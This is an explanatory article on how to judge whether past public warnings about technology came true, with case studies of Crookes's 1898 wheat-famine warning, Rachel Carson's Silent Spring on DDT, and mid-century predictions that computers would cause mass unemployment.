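# How well past popular warnings about technology predicted what happened

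## What it means for a warning to come true

A popular warning is a book, campaign or public statement telling a wide audience that some development will cause serious harm. In the twentieth century, scientists, writers and campaigners warned the public about pesticides, computers, population growth, the exhaustion of resources, nuclear weapons and reactors, engineered microbes, damage to the ozone layer and the climate, and finally a fault in the way computers stored dates. Only some of the harm occurred. Where it did not, the warning may have been mistaken, people may have acted on it in time, or something unrelated may have prevented the harm.

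People now argue about the record of past warnings because of artificial intelligence. Those who doubt that AI is dangerous point to famines and shortages that experts predicted but that never came, while those who fear it point to disasters that never happened because somebody raised the alarm. Both arguments depend on knowing which warnings were wrong and which prevented the disaster, and telling them apart is harder than it might seem.

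### Why a warning is hard to score

Weather forecasts are easy to score. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about seventy of them, and the forecast has no effect on the rain. A warning is different because the person who makes it usually hopes it will turn out false. An engineer who says a bridge is about to collapse wants the authorities to repair it. If they do, the bridge stands, and motorists may reasonably doubt that the warning was needed.

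The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of predictions that change what they predict. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that is solvent in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect the comet's orbit.

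In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that what it foretold does not happen. He did not discuss it further there, but referred readers to his 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates that paper's idea with warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. It says the warnings helped to spur the farm science that made starvation unlikely, a causal claim that needs evidence.

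Merton noticed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Critics of a self-defeating prophecy make the opposite mistake, citing the course of events as proof that the prophet was wrong. Suppose a town builds a flood wall, the river rises, and the water reaches only a few cellars. Residents conclude that the flood was never much of a threat. Judging a danger unreal because preparation kept the damage small is called the preparedness paradox. The phrase goes back to at least 1949 and returned to wide use during the COVID-19 pandemic.

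The paradox is real, and it also lets anyone whose forecast failed claim that the forecast worked. Merton could say with confidence that the rumour in his parable was false, and that the bank would otherwise have survived for years, because he had made up the bank. But for a real warning, somebody has to establish what would have happened had people ignored it.

### The parts of a warning, and the possible verdicts

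Most warnings combine several claims. Suppose an engineer says, "That dam is cracked, and before spring it will burst and drown the whole valley." The warning contains a hazard claim (what causes the harm), a size claim (how large the harm will be) and a date claim (by when). If the dam gives way nine years later and floods two farms, the engineer was right about the hazard but wrong about the size and date. An admirer might score only the hazard claim and say the warning came true, while a detractor might score only the date claim and call it a false alarm, without either saying anything untrue. Scoring the claims separately at least shows what they disagree about.

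Some warnings are also conditional, meaning that they predict harm unless people take a stated action. For example, the valley will flood unless the council rebuilds the dam. Others predict harm whatever people do. Authors often mix the two, and after the event they tend to remember stating the conditions more clearly than they did. So only the wording they published before anyone knew the outcome counts.

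Each claim can then receive one of five verdicts.

- A claim is "borne out" if the harm happened roughly as stated.
- It is "averted" if the harm did not happen and there is evidence that action prompted by the warning prevented it.
- It is "prevented by something else" if the harm did not happen because of developments the warning did not cause.
- It has "failed" if the stated conditions held and the harm did not come, or was far smaller than stated.
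- It is "untested" if the technology or the date has not arrived, or if the outcome cannot tell a good warning from a bad one. A warning of a one-in-ten chance of an accident, followed by no accident, is of this kind: no accident was the likelier result even if the warning was sound.

"Averted" must be the hardest verdict to earn, because people whose warnings did not come true would like to claim it. The warning must have named an action, or at least a recognisable kind of action; otherwise its defenders could call any later event the response. People must then have taken that action on a scale large enough to matter, and partly because of the warning. The warning need not have been the main cause, since laws and inventions have many causes.

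The last requirement is evidence that the harm would have happened if nobody had acted. The best evidence is a natural experiment, which compares places or groups that acted with similar ones that did not. If one valley repaired its cracked dam, and a neighbouring valley left a similar dam alone and lost a village, the repair probably prevented a similar loss. When the whole world acted at once, no such comparison exists, and the evidence has to come from a model. Someone needs to have checked that model against observations, because an unchecked model only expresses the original warning as equations.

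An unconditional prediction is false if people prevent the predicted event. For example, if an author says that famine will come whatever anyone does, and farmers then prevent it, the author was wrong, even if the prediction did some good by frightening people into action.

### A worked example: Crookes and the wheat famine of 1931

On 7 September 1898 the British chemist Sir William Crookes, as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, told a meeting in Bristol that civilised nations were "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". His argument in *Address of the President before the British Association* was mostly arithmetic. The number of people who lived on wheat bread had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million by 1898, and each needed about 4.5 bushels a year, including seed. Wheat covered about 163 million acres and yielded an average of 12.7 bushels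 an acre. Crookes reviewed the wheat-growing countries one by one and concluded that they could add at most another 100 million acres. These would yield 1,270 million more bushels, just enough to keep up with population growth until 1931.

After that, the only way to get more wheat would be to raise the yield, which required nitrogen. Wheat cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. It needs nitrogen "fixed" in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. Crookes cited trials at Rothamsted, the English agricultural research station, where a field averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure and 36.4 over the next thirteen with nitrate and other minerals. The world's main source of fixed nitrogen was a desert deposit in Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons of nitrate a year. Raising the average world yield to 20 bushels an acre would take another 12 million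 tons annually, and Crookes estimated that the deposit would last no more than four years at that rate.

He told the meeting that chemists would have to come to the rescue, and he suggested how. A strong electric current makes the nitrogen in air burn, and the product can be turned into nitrate. Chilean nitrate cost £7 10s. a ton. Nitrate made with electricity from steam engines would cost £26 a ton, but with cheap water power of the kind then on sale at Niagara it might cost £5.

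The hazard claim is that wheat will fall short of what the population needs without a new source of fixed nitrogen, and the date claim is 1931. The size claim is ambiguous. A note in the third edition of *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917) puts the 1931 shortfall at 17 million bushels out of a requirement of 3,357 million, or half of one per cent. Crookes did expect the world to need another 330 million bushels ten years later, with no land left to grow them on. But he also told his audience in the address that unless chemists fixed nitrogen, "the great Caucasian race" would be "squeezed out of existence" by peoples who did not live on wheat. Anyone scoring the size of this warning has to decide whether Crookes meant a shortfall the size of a bad harvest or the end of a people.

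Crookes's warning was conditional on wasteful farming continuing. In a preface of 1899 he called his remarks "a warning rather than" a prophecy, and he invited critics to stone him as a false prophet if events refuted him after "another generation of wasteful culture". Some of his supporting predictions were unconditional. He thought it almost certain that within a generation the United States would eat all its own wheat and start importing, and he expected Canada to have at most 12 million acres under wheat in twenty-five years' time.

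No famine came in 1931. In September of that year, Sir John Russell spoke to the agricultural section of the same association about a glut of food. Russell (1931) wrote in *The Changing Outlook in Agriculture* that the world could now produce far more food than it could consume, and that low prices had left arable farmers in all civilised countries "deeply depressed".

By then chemists had also done what Crookes asked, though by a different method. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure, over a catalyst. The chemical company BASF bought the rights, and a team under Carl Bosch had the method, now called the Haber-Bosch process, working on an industrial scale by 1913. Crookes had proposed burning the air with electricity, which a works in southern Norway did for some years. The difference in method should not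 count against him, because the action he called for was fixing nitrogen from the air at a price farmers could pay.

People also began making nitrogen fertiliser from the air on a large scale, although later than the usual account implies. By 1931, Russell could describe the air as the chief source of nitrogen fertiliser. But in 1917 Crookes reported that the average world yield was still only 13 bushels an acre, barely above the 12.7 he had started from, and he found this disquieting. The world's harvest had grown by 43 per cent over three decades, so in the first half of the period he was worried about, the extra wheat came mainly from extra land.

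### Did the warning cause the remedy?

There is some evidence that Crookes's speech helped. *1900 On the brink of famine*, a company history from Hydro, the Norwegian firm that grew out of the electric method, says the speech fuelled concern about food across several continents. That is plausible, and public worry may well have made it easier to find investors, but a company also has reason to make its origins sound important.

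The evidence on the other side is stronger. Crookes himself told the Bristol meeting that chemists had been trying to fix nitrogen "for years past", with partial success. Wikipedia's *History of the Haber process* dates one working method, devised by the German chemists Adolf Frank and Nikodem Caro, to 1895. The problem of making ammonia from its elements was even older, and Johnson (2022) traces it in *Making Ammonia* to the beginning of the nineteenth century. Haber came to it through his interest in the thermodynamics of gas reactions, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Haber, Fritz*. Bosch recalled in his Nobel lecture (1932) that Haber approached BASF in 1908 after studying the equilibrium between ammonia, hydrogen and nitrogen.

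Germany also had its own reasons for wanting the process. It imported nitrate from Chile, where supplies were running down, and used it in both explosives and fertiliser, so being cut off from Chile would threaten its supply of both. Lord Rhondda, Britain's wartime Food Controller, wrote the introduction to the 1917 edition of Crookes's book and paid for its publication. He credited another German chemist, Wilhelm Ostwald, with working on synthetic nitrates because he foresaw a blockade. Rhondda wrote that in Britain, where the speech had "roused all thoughtful minds", "comparatively little has been done". If the warning had produced the remedy, we would expect the remedy to appear first in Britain, where the warning was heard. Outweighing this would take evidence such as a letter from Haber or a BASF board paper citing the speech.

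People who looked back from the early 1930s disagreed about whether there would have been a famine without synthetic nitrogen. Russell thought Crookes's figures "remarkably accurate" and had no doubt that the world would have been starving if science and practice had stood still since 1898. The American economist Joseph Davis published a post-mortem of the forecast in 1932. According to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), he examined every element of the argument to find out why the forecast "had been so wrong", and came to think that politics and society, far more than nature, stood in the way of better living standards.

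The two are closer than they sound. Russell imagined all of science stopping, and much of what he credited had nothing to do with nitrogen. Breeders produced wheats for dry parts of Australia. Tractors and combine harvesters let one family work 320 or 640 acres where 160 had been the norm. On the Canadian prairies, settlers had been sowing Red Fife, a wheat that resisted rust and frost, since the railway opened in 1886, twelve years before Crookes spoke. In his own presidential address of 1930, which a New Zealand newspaper reported as *Debt to Science* (1930), the botanist F. O. Bower gave breeding as much credit as synthetic nitrogen and traced both to "research independently pursued".

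Crookes's estimates of land look worst by this standard. His twelve million Canadian acres would produce about 150 million bushels at the average world yield. By 1917 he was citing an estimate that Canada might one day produce 1,000 million, and the United States as much again. In reply to the original speech, the Boston pamphleteer Edward Atkinson had claimed that unused American land alone could grow 960 million bushels if the price were high enough. Crookes still disputed Atkinson's broader claim that America could feed the whole world, but he conceded that on some points his critics "have been proved to be justified".

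There is also no good untreated case to compare against. Britain is a poor one because it bought most of its wheat on the world market, and so benefited from whatever other countries did to raise their yields. It had no wheat famine in 1931, though it used less than a third as much nitrogen fertiliser per acre as Germany and grew only a fifth of its own wheat. The Rothamsted plots are a proper comparison, but they prove only that nitrogen raises yields, which nobody disputed, and cannot show that the world was about to run out of land.

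Crookes's warning as a whole is best classed as "prevented by something else" rather than "averted", because the causes were machinery, plant breeding, new land, and a chemical process that was probably coming anyway. Taken alone, his date claim is closer to "failed", since supply was exceeding his estimates while yields had hardly changed. His hazard claim has held up much better. More than a century later, Johnson gives synthetic ammonia a central role in food production.

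### Which warnings to examine

Crookes spoke two years too early to be included with the twentieth-century warnings that follow, and he addressed a learned audience, although he knew the newspapers would carry his words everywhere. The warnings in all eight groups date from the twentieth century, reached a very large public, and are old enough for at least some of their claims to be scored.

People remember a warning because it was frightening or embarrassingly wrong, or because it led to a law. A dull, accurate warning is unlikely to become famous. A count of hits and misses among famous warnings may therefore be a poor guide to the rest, but people still use famous warnings as precedents. Three days after Crookes's Bristol speech, The Spectator had already compared his warning to the most sensational one available, the economist Stanley Jevons's warning of 1865 that the coal would run out.

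## Silent Spring and synthetic pesticides

During the Second World War, armies dusted soldiers and refugees with the insecticide DDT to kill the lice that carry typhus. From 1945 farmers, foresters and town councils sprayed it on fields, woods and street trees. In *Silent Spring*, the American marine biologist Rachel Carson (1962) warned that DDT and related chemicals were poisoning much more than insects.

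Three of Carson's claims are specific enough to check against what happened. She said long-lasting pesticides build up from prey to predator and kill birds or stop them breeding. She said insects were becoming resistant, which drove people to use ever stronger poisons. She also believed cancer was already increasing and expected it to increase further as the exposures of the 1940s and 1950s took effect.

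Carson gave almost no dates, and it is hard to say how much harm she expected. Her book opens with an imaginary town where the birds, bees and fish have vanished and children die within hours of falling ill. She explained that each of these disasters had happened somewhere and that the tragedy "may easily become a stark reality we all shall know", though the chapters that follow are more careful.

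Carson wrote in *Silent Spring*, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," although people often remember the book as a demand to ban pesticides. She admired apple growers in Nova Scotia who relied mainly on the natural enemies of pests, used very weak DDT sprays in some situations, and spent 10 to 20 per cent of what most other apple regions spent on insecticide. She also quoted with approval a Dutch official's advice to spray as little as possible. She was therefore warning of the harm that would follow if people went on spraying as they were.

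### How DDT reaches a bird's egg

DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat, and animals are slow to get rid of it. They turn much of it into a similar compound, DDE, which lasts even longer. A small fish eats many times its own weight in plankton over its life. It burns most of that food for energy but stores much of the DDT in its fat. A bigger fish eats many small ones, and a bird eats many of the bigger fish, so the animals at the top of the food chain have the highest concentrations.

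Carson's main example was Clear Lake in California, where pest controllers used DDD, another close relative of DDT, against gnats. The strongest dose was 0.02 parts per million of water. Plankton contained about 5 parts per million, 250 times as much (Carson wrote 25 times, apparently a slip). Plant-eating fish contained 40 to 300 parts per million, and one predatory fish contained 2,500. The fat of grebes, which eat fish, contained 1,600. Fat holds more DDD than the rest of the body, so comparing the grebes' fat with the water somewhat exaggerates the build-up. But the number of nesting pairs of grebes had fallen from more than 1,000 to about 30.

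Carson suspected that pesticides in the egg starved the embryo of energy. Biologists discovered only after her death in 1964 that the more important effect was on the shell. A bird makes the shell in a gland that draws calcium from the blood, and DDE interferes with that supply. *David S. Miller*, a memorial article about the American biochemist, credits him and his colleagues with showing in 1975 and 1976 that DDE does this by inhibiting an enzyme that helps move calcium across the gland. Later researchers proposed that DDE also disturbs the gland's chemical signals, and the details remain in dispute.

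A bird may crush thin-shelled eggs by sitting on them. When brown pelicans failed to breed in 1969, their eggshells were 35 per cent thinner than normal. *The avian egg exhibits general allometric invariances in mechanical design*, an engineering study, estimates that such thinning cut the safety margin from 3.8 times the load of a sitting bird to 1.8 times.

### Separating DDT from other causes

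In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared peregrine falcon eggs from museums and nests. His index of shell thickness stayed around 2 from 1900 to 1945 and then dropped to about 1.5, according to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same pattern in three declining species of American birds of prey, whose eggshells had thinned by 19 per cent or more from 1947. The timing fits DDT, but also many other things that arrived after the war.

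Feeding experiments showed that DDE could thin eggshells. *DDE thins eggshells and lowers reproductive success of captive black ducks* (Longcore, Samson and Whittendale, 1971) reported that ducks given food containing 10 or 30 parts per million of DDE laid eggs with shells 18 to 24 per cent thinner around the middle than those of undosed ducks. At the higher dose, 21 per cent of the eggs cracked, compared with 2 per cent among undosed birds. *Eggshell breakage by incubating black ducks fed DDE* (Longcore and Samson, 1973) reported that when hens sat on their own eggs, instead of the eggs being put in an incubator, dosed birds produced a fifth as many ducklings as undosed birds.

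These ducks' eggs contained more DDE than many wild birds' eggs, so the results do not apply directly to wild birds. Species also differ in sensitivity, and chickens and quail barely respond to DDE, which misled some early sceptics. *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel* partly addressed these problems by comparing captive and wild kestrels. A given amount of DDE in the egg was associated with the same amount of thinning in both groups.

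The best field evidence comes from ospreys, fish-eating hawks that were failing in Connecticut but doing better in Maryland. In the late 1960s the ecologist Paul Spitzer and his colleagues swapped eggs between the two states. If disturbance, weather or bad parenting had caused the failures, Connecticut eggs should have done better in Maryland and Maryland eggs worse in Connecticut. Instead, 30 Connecticut eggs hatched no better under Maryland birds, and 45 Maryland eggs hatched at their normal rate under Connecticut birds, so the problem was in the eggs themselves. Spitzer also moved Maryland nestlings to Connecticut, and almost all of them fledged, according to All About Birds' *Lessons from the Osprey Garden*, so food was not short.

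It was not yet clear which chemical was to blame. *Effects of environmental pollutants on Connecticut and Maryland ospreys* (Wiemeyer, Spitzer and Krantz, 1975) reported 8.9 parts per million of DDE in Connecticut eggs and 2.4 in Maryland eggs. But the Connecticut eggs also had more of the insecticide dieldrin and nearly six times as much PCB, a group of industrial chemicals, and the researchers thought all three had probably contributed. *Organochlorine pesticides, polychlorinated biphenyls, and mercury in osprey eggs* (Wiemeyer, 1988) compared the contaminants using eggs from the 1970s. DDE was the most closely related to shell thickness, and the others had no apparent effect on shells or breeding. Shells were 10 per cent thinner at 2.0 parts per million of DDE and 20 per cent thinner at 8.7. The earlier eggs fit this well, since Maryland shells had thinned by 10 per cent and Connecticut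 shells by 18.

Places that sprayed more DDT lost more birds. New Jersey used it intensively against mosquitoes from about 1946 to 1966, and its ospreys kept declining into the 1970s. Nearby states used much less, and *Mid-Atlantic coast osprey population* (1977) reports stable or growing numbers in parts of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. DDE in eggs was highest where the birds had declined most.

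DDT's role in the decline of peregrines is less certain in Britain. Many biologists there think that dieldrin and similar seed treatments, which poisoned adult birds directly, did more than DDT to reduce their numbers after 1955. If they are right, the case against DDT is weaker, but this does little to undermine Carson's warning, because she warned about dieldrin too.

### The ban and the recovery

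In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the new US Environmental Protection Agency, banned almost all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. The lower 48 states had only 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963, according to Space Daily's *In the early 1960s, mother bald eagles across the United States* (2026). By 2007, when the government took the eagle off the endangered list, there were nearly 10,000 pairs. A survey in 2018 and 2019 put the number above 70,000, though part of that increase came from a better counting method. Great Island in Connecticut had only one osprey nest left in 1974. The Rachel Carson Council's *Osprey* reports that the whole state now has more than 300 active nests.

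Congress also helped the birds by protecting endangered species and their habitat, and conservationists released thousands of captive-bred peregrines, so peregrine numbers alone are weak evidence of the ban's effect. But US law had protected bald eagles from shooting since 1940, and their numbers collapsed anyway. Carson described the records of Charles Broley, a retired banker who ringed young eagles on the Florida coast. He used to find about 125 active nests a year, but in 1957 he found 43 occupied nests with eight eaglets in total, and in 1958 he found one eaglet.

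The birds' recovery passes the three-part test for calling a harm averted. Carson had named a recognisable action, using far less of the persistent pesticides, and people took it. Unlike in Crookes's case, documents connect the warning to the response. President Kennedy's science advisers reviewed pesticides after the book caused a public row, and in 1963 they recommended phasing out the persistent ones. They wrote that the public had been generally unaware of the danger until *Silent Spring*. The ospreys show what happened where spraying was heavy.

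Still, Carson's warning was only one reason DDT use declined. American use had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 15 million by the early 1970s, partly because newer products killed many pests that DDT no longer did. DDT use would probably have declined without Carson, but later and less completely.

The losses that fish-eating birds and birds of prey had already suffered support Carson's claim that pesticides were a hazard, and further losses were probably averted. But she overestimated the scale of the harm. She thought the bald eagle might be dying out, yet Alaska kept a large population throughout. She also described the American robin as apparently on the verge of extinction. Robins did die in large numbers where towns sprayed elm trees, but they remained among the most common birds across the continent. She was right that DDT would linger. *Continuing Persistence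 and Biomagnification of DDT and Metabolites* found that robins in fruit orchards still carry DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, at levels that other researchers have linked to smaller brains in nestlings.

### Resistant insects

Spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Carson reported that the number of resistant species had grown from about a dozen before 1945 to 137 in 1960. Much of this described what had already happened, but she also predicted that the increase would continue. Researchers have now recorded resistance to at least one pesticide in more than 600 species of insects, mites and ticks.

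Carson was right that synthetic pesticides were hazardous. Her fear that chemists would run out of replacements has not come true so far, although they came close for a few pests. In general, they kept finding new kinds of insecticide, and farm yields rose.

### Cancer

Carson's evidence that cancer was increasing was weak. She noted that the disease caused 4 per cent of American deaths in 1900 and 15 per cent in 1958. But far fewer people were dying young of infections by then, so more lived long enough to get cancer. Her figure that cancer caused 12 per cent of deaths among children aged one to fourteen has the same problem. That share can rise while the number of children with cancer stays the same, because fewer die of diphtheria.

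Carson would look right today by her own measure, the share of deaths caused by cancer, which is now roughly a fifth in the United States. Statisticians remove the effect of an ageing population by calculating what the death rate would be if the mix of ages had never changed. This adjusted rate rose until 1991, mainly because of lung cancer from smoking, and has since fallen by about a third, to well below its level when Carson wrote. She relied heavily on Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who, as the science writer Matt Ridley points out, dismissed the theory that cigarettes cause lung cancer as "overpropagandized".

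Better treatment also lowers the death rate, so the number of new cases is a fairer test, although screening inflates it by finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system that Carson specifically worried about, is an awkward case for her critics. Its adjusted rate in the United States nearly doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. AIDS and improved diagnosis explain some of the increase, but may not explain all of it.

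DDT may well cause some cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The agency had strong evidence that DDT causes cancer in animals, and limited evidence that it causes lymphoma and cancers of the liver and testicles in people. Red meat is in the same category, which reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk.

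Most studies that measured DDE in adult women's blood found no link to breast cancer, but they may have measured it at the wrong age. Barbara Cohn and colleagues used blood that women in Oakland, California, had given during or just after pregnancy between 1959 and 1967. In 2007 they reported a link between DDT and breast cancer before age 50 in women who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use in 1945. Among these women, those with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of those with the least. Women who were 14 or older in 1945 showed no such link. In 2015 the team found almost four times the risk of breast cancer among daughters whose mothers had the highest levels of one form of DDT during pregnancy.

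These effects are large, but they are based on small numbers of cancers, 129 in the earlier study and 103 in the later one. The studies are difficult to repeat because few other researchers have stored blood from those years. If the results hold, DDT harmed some people who were exposed to it very young, and Carson was right to worry about exposure before birth.

The large general increase in cancer that Carson expected did not come, and the 1972 ban on DDT cannot explain why. By then Americans had been absorbing DDT for more than 25 years. Carson said that cancers from chemicals could take 15 to 30 years or more to appear, so a large increase caused by those exposures should have been obvious by the 1990s. The narrower claim that DDT causes some human cancer has reasonable support but is not settled.

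### Did Carson cause malaria deaths?

Some critics hold Carson responsible for millions of deaths from malaria. Their strongest argument is that *Silent Spring* helped give DDT such a bad reputation that aid donors and health ministries avoided it even where it was the best tool available. This argument does not depend on a ban on DDT in Africa. Spraying DDT on the inside walls of houses kills the mosquitoes that rest there, and it uses tiny amounts compared with farming. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, had nearly three million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963. *Silent Spring* focused on the failures of such spraying programmes and gave little space to the lives they saved.

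South Africa is their best example. In 1996 it replaced DDT with pyrethroid insecticides, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito resistant to pyrethroids returned, and in 2000 the country had about 64,000 malaria cases and more than 400 deaths. It brought DDT back that year and soon afterwards introduced a better drug in the worst-affected province. By 2002 cases had fallen to about 16,000.

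But the larger charge doesn't fit the order of events. Ceylon stopped routine spraying in the early 1960s because malaria seemed beaten and spraying cost money. Cases there passed half a million in 1969, three years before the United States banned DDT. The American ban exempted public health uses and let manufacturers keep exporting DDT. The Stockholm Convention, the 2001 treaty that restricts persistent pollutants worldwide, also allows its use against disease-carrying insects. India never stopped using DDT, yet its recorded cases rose from about 50,000 in 1961 to more than six million in 1976, as mosquitoes became resistant and the programme ran short of money and staff. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign, which ended in 1969, had left out most of tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur.

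Carson also foresaw the resistance problem. She wrote that "no responsible person contends that insect-borne disease should be ignored", and reported that the number of resistant malaria-carrying mosquito species had risen from 5 in 1956 to 28 in 1960. Farm spraying added to resistance in several countries, so using less DDT on crops, as she wanted, would have kept it useful against malaria for longer. The evidence supports a much smaller charge, that the reaction against DDT sometimes delayed spraying that would have saved lives. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many lives were lost this way, or of how much of the reaction her book caused.

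### Fewer birds and insects today

Bird numbers are falling again, though mostly among different species. In 2019 Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that North America had 2.9 billion fewer birds than in 1970, a loss of 29 per cent. Grassland birds had fallen by about half, while birds of prey had increased. In 2017 Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported that the weight of flying insects caught in traps in German nature reserves had dropped by more than 75 per cent in 27 years. A 2020 analysis led by Roel van Klink found more mixed trends at sites in many countries, with land insects declining by about 9 per cent a decade and freshwater insects increasing.

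DDT cannot be the main cause of declines that continued for decades after most rich countries stopped using it. Some researchers suspect neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers have used widely since the 1990s. These dissolve in water and do not build up in fat as DDT does, so they would harm birds mainly by killing the insects that birds eat. Carson wrote that treetop warblers suffered in this way too, from a shortage of food as well as from eating poisoned insects. In 2014, Hallmann and another team found that insect-eating birds in the Netherlands declined faster where streams and ditches contained more of one neonicotinoid, even after allowing for changes in land use.

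The link between current pesticides and bird declines is a correlation, and no experiment like the osprey egg swap has tested whether the pesticides are the cause. Ploughed-up grassland, lost hedges, fertiliser and a warming climate often occur in the same places as the sprays. Until someone separates their effects, Carson's wider claim that pesticides would empty the countryside of birds remains untested for the chemicals farmers use now.

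## Computers, lost jobs and lost privacy

While Carson was writing about pesticides, other writers were warning the public about computers. Some said computers would put most people out of work, and others said they would let governments and companies keep a file on everyone. The warning about jobs is easier to check than most of *Silent Spring* because the United States has counted its workers every month since the 1940s.

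### Wiener's automatic factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought computers would replace human judgement as engines had replaced muscle (*The Human Use of Human Beings*, 1950). He pointed out that factories already had gauges that reported thickness or temperature electrically, and motors that opened valves. A computer, he argued, could read the gauges, compare the readings with a plan and adjust the motors. It could also do most of the clerical work. The largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Wiener expected that a mass-produced one good enough to run a factory would cost only a few thousand.

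Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s, when as many as a quarter of American workers had no job, seem "a pleasant joke". He expected the machines to come into wide use in "ten to twenty years", or in less than five if the United States fought a major power like Russia.

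Wiener also tried to prompt action by writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, on 13 August 1949. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said that computers would lead to "the factory without employees", and that the unemployment would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". His warning therefore depended on owners bringing in the machines for quick profit. By the second edition of his book, in 1954, two meetings with business managers had left him less pessimistic.

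He also worried that powerful machines would carry out people's literal instructions instead of what people ought to have asked for. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* treats all his warnings as prophecies that did not come true. But this warning had no date and concerned machines far more capable than any that existed for decades afterwards, so employment figures can't be used to judge it.

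### The Triple Revolution and The End of Work

On 22 March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson an open memorandum about automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. According to Akarinohon's encyclopaedia entry *The Triple Revolution*, the memorandum was largely based on the ideas of the futurist Robert Theobald. The signatories expected computers and self-regulating machines to make output almost unlimited with fewer and fewer workers. They wanted large public works to ease the change and, in the longer run, an income for everyone, whether or not they had a job. They set no date, but a magazine article of the time, republished by CESJ (2012), reported that they thought a job crisis was imminent.

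The American campaigner Jeremy Rifkin revived the warning in *The End of Work* (Rifkin, 1995), which predicted a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs". In an article for Mother Jones that year, he wrote that automation might displace as many as 90 million of the 124 million American workers. He listed secretaries, bank tellers, telephone operators and librarians among the occupations "destined for virtual extinction", and he expected a deep recession before the 1996 election. He went further in an interview with Harris about a year later (*Jeremy Rifkin*), saying that many office jobs would probably be gone in five years and that the blue-collar factory worker would have virtually disappeared from the world by 2020.

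### The commission that disagreed

Thirteen days before the memorandum arrived, Johnson had already used his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson, 1964) to ask Congress for a national commission on automation. The commission's fourteen members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM. They published their findings two years later in *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966).

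To judge whether a technological revolution was under way, the commission examined how fast output per hour of work was growing. The rate had averaged about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and 3.2 per cent since 1947. Output per hour would double in 36 years at the old rate and in a little over 20 at the new one. The commission considered this a substantial change but saw no sign that machines were about to make paid work obsolete.

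The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. It reasoned that if each worker produces 2.8 per cent more every year and the number of people wanting work grows by 1.9 per cent, the country must sell about 4.7 per cent more goods and services each year to keep everyone employed, or just over 4 per cent if working hours get shorter. Unemployment rose between 1953 and 1960, when output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and fell afterwards, when output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," provided that governments keep demand growing.

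Events seemed to support the commission's view. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, notes that unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported. But the Vietnam War and the 1964 tax cut were both adding to demand, so the low rate was weaker evidence than it looked. The commission also projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, assuming 3 per cent unemployment. Actual employment came within about three million of that figure, but unemployment was 8.5 per cent, after an oil shock and a recession that the commission had not foreseen.

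The two sides also disagreed less about policy than about the forecast. The commission recommended a minimum family income and government jobs for people nobody else would hire. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency.

### What happened to employment

The table gives annual averages from the official household survey. The 1950 figures are in *Selected labor market indicators*, and the 1980 figures are in *Civilian Population—Employment Status*. The participation rate is the share of civilians aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The last row is for 2019, before the pandemic and the wide use of generative AI.

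| Year | People in work (millions) | Share of adults in work | Participation rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 58.9 | 56.1% | 59.2% | 5.3% |
| 1964 | 69.3 | 55.7% | 58.7% | 5.2% |
| 1980 | 99.3 | 59.2% | 63.8% | 7.1% |
| 1995 | 124.9 | 62.9% | 66.6% | 5.6% |
| 2019 | 157.5 | 60.8% | 63.1% | 3.7% |

Wiener was wrong about how much unemployment automation would cause and when. In the twenty years after his book, average annual unemployment never exceeded 6.8 per cent, and in 1969 it was 3.5 per cent. This was partly because the machines he predicted arrived later than he expected, and nobody had built an automatic car factory by 1970. But even in 2019, when computers were standard in factories and offices, a larger share of adults had jobs than when he wrote.

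It would be generous to credit the warnings with averting the disaster they predicted. Governments did keep demand growing, but Congress passed the 1964 tax cut before the Triple Revolution memorandum appeared. Owners also kept buying machines for profit, as Wiener had feared.

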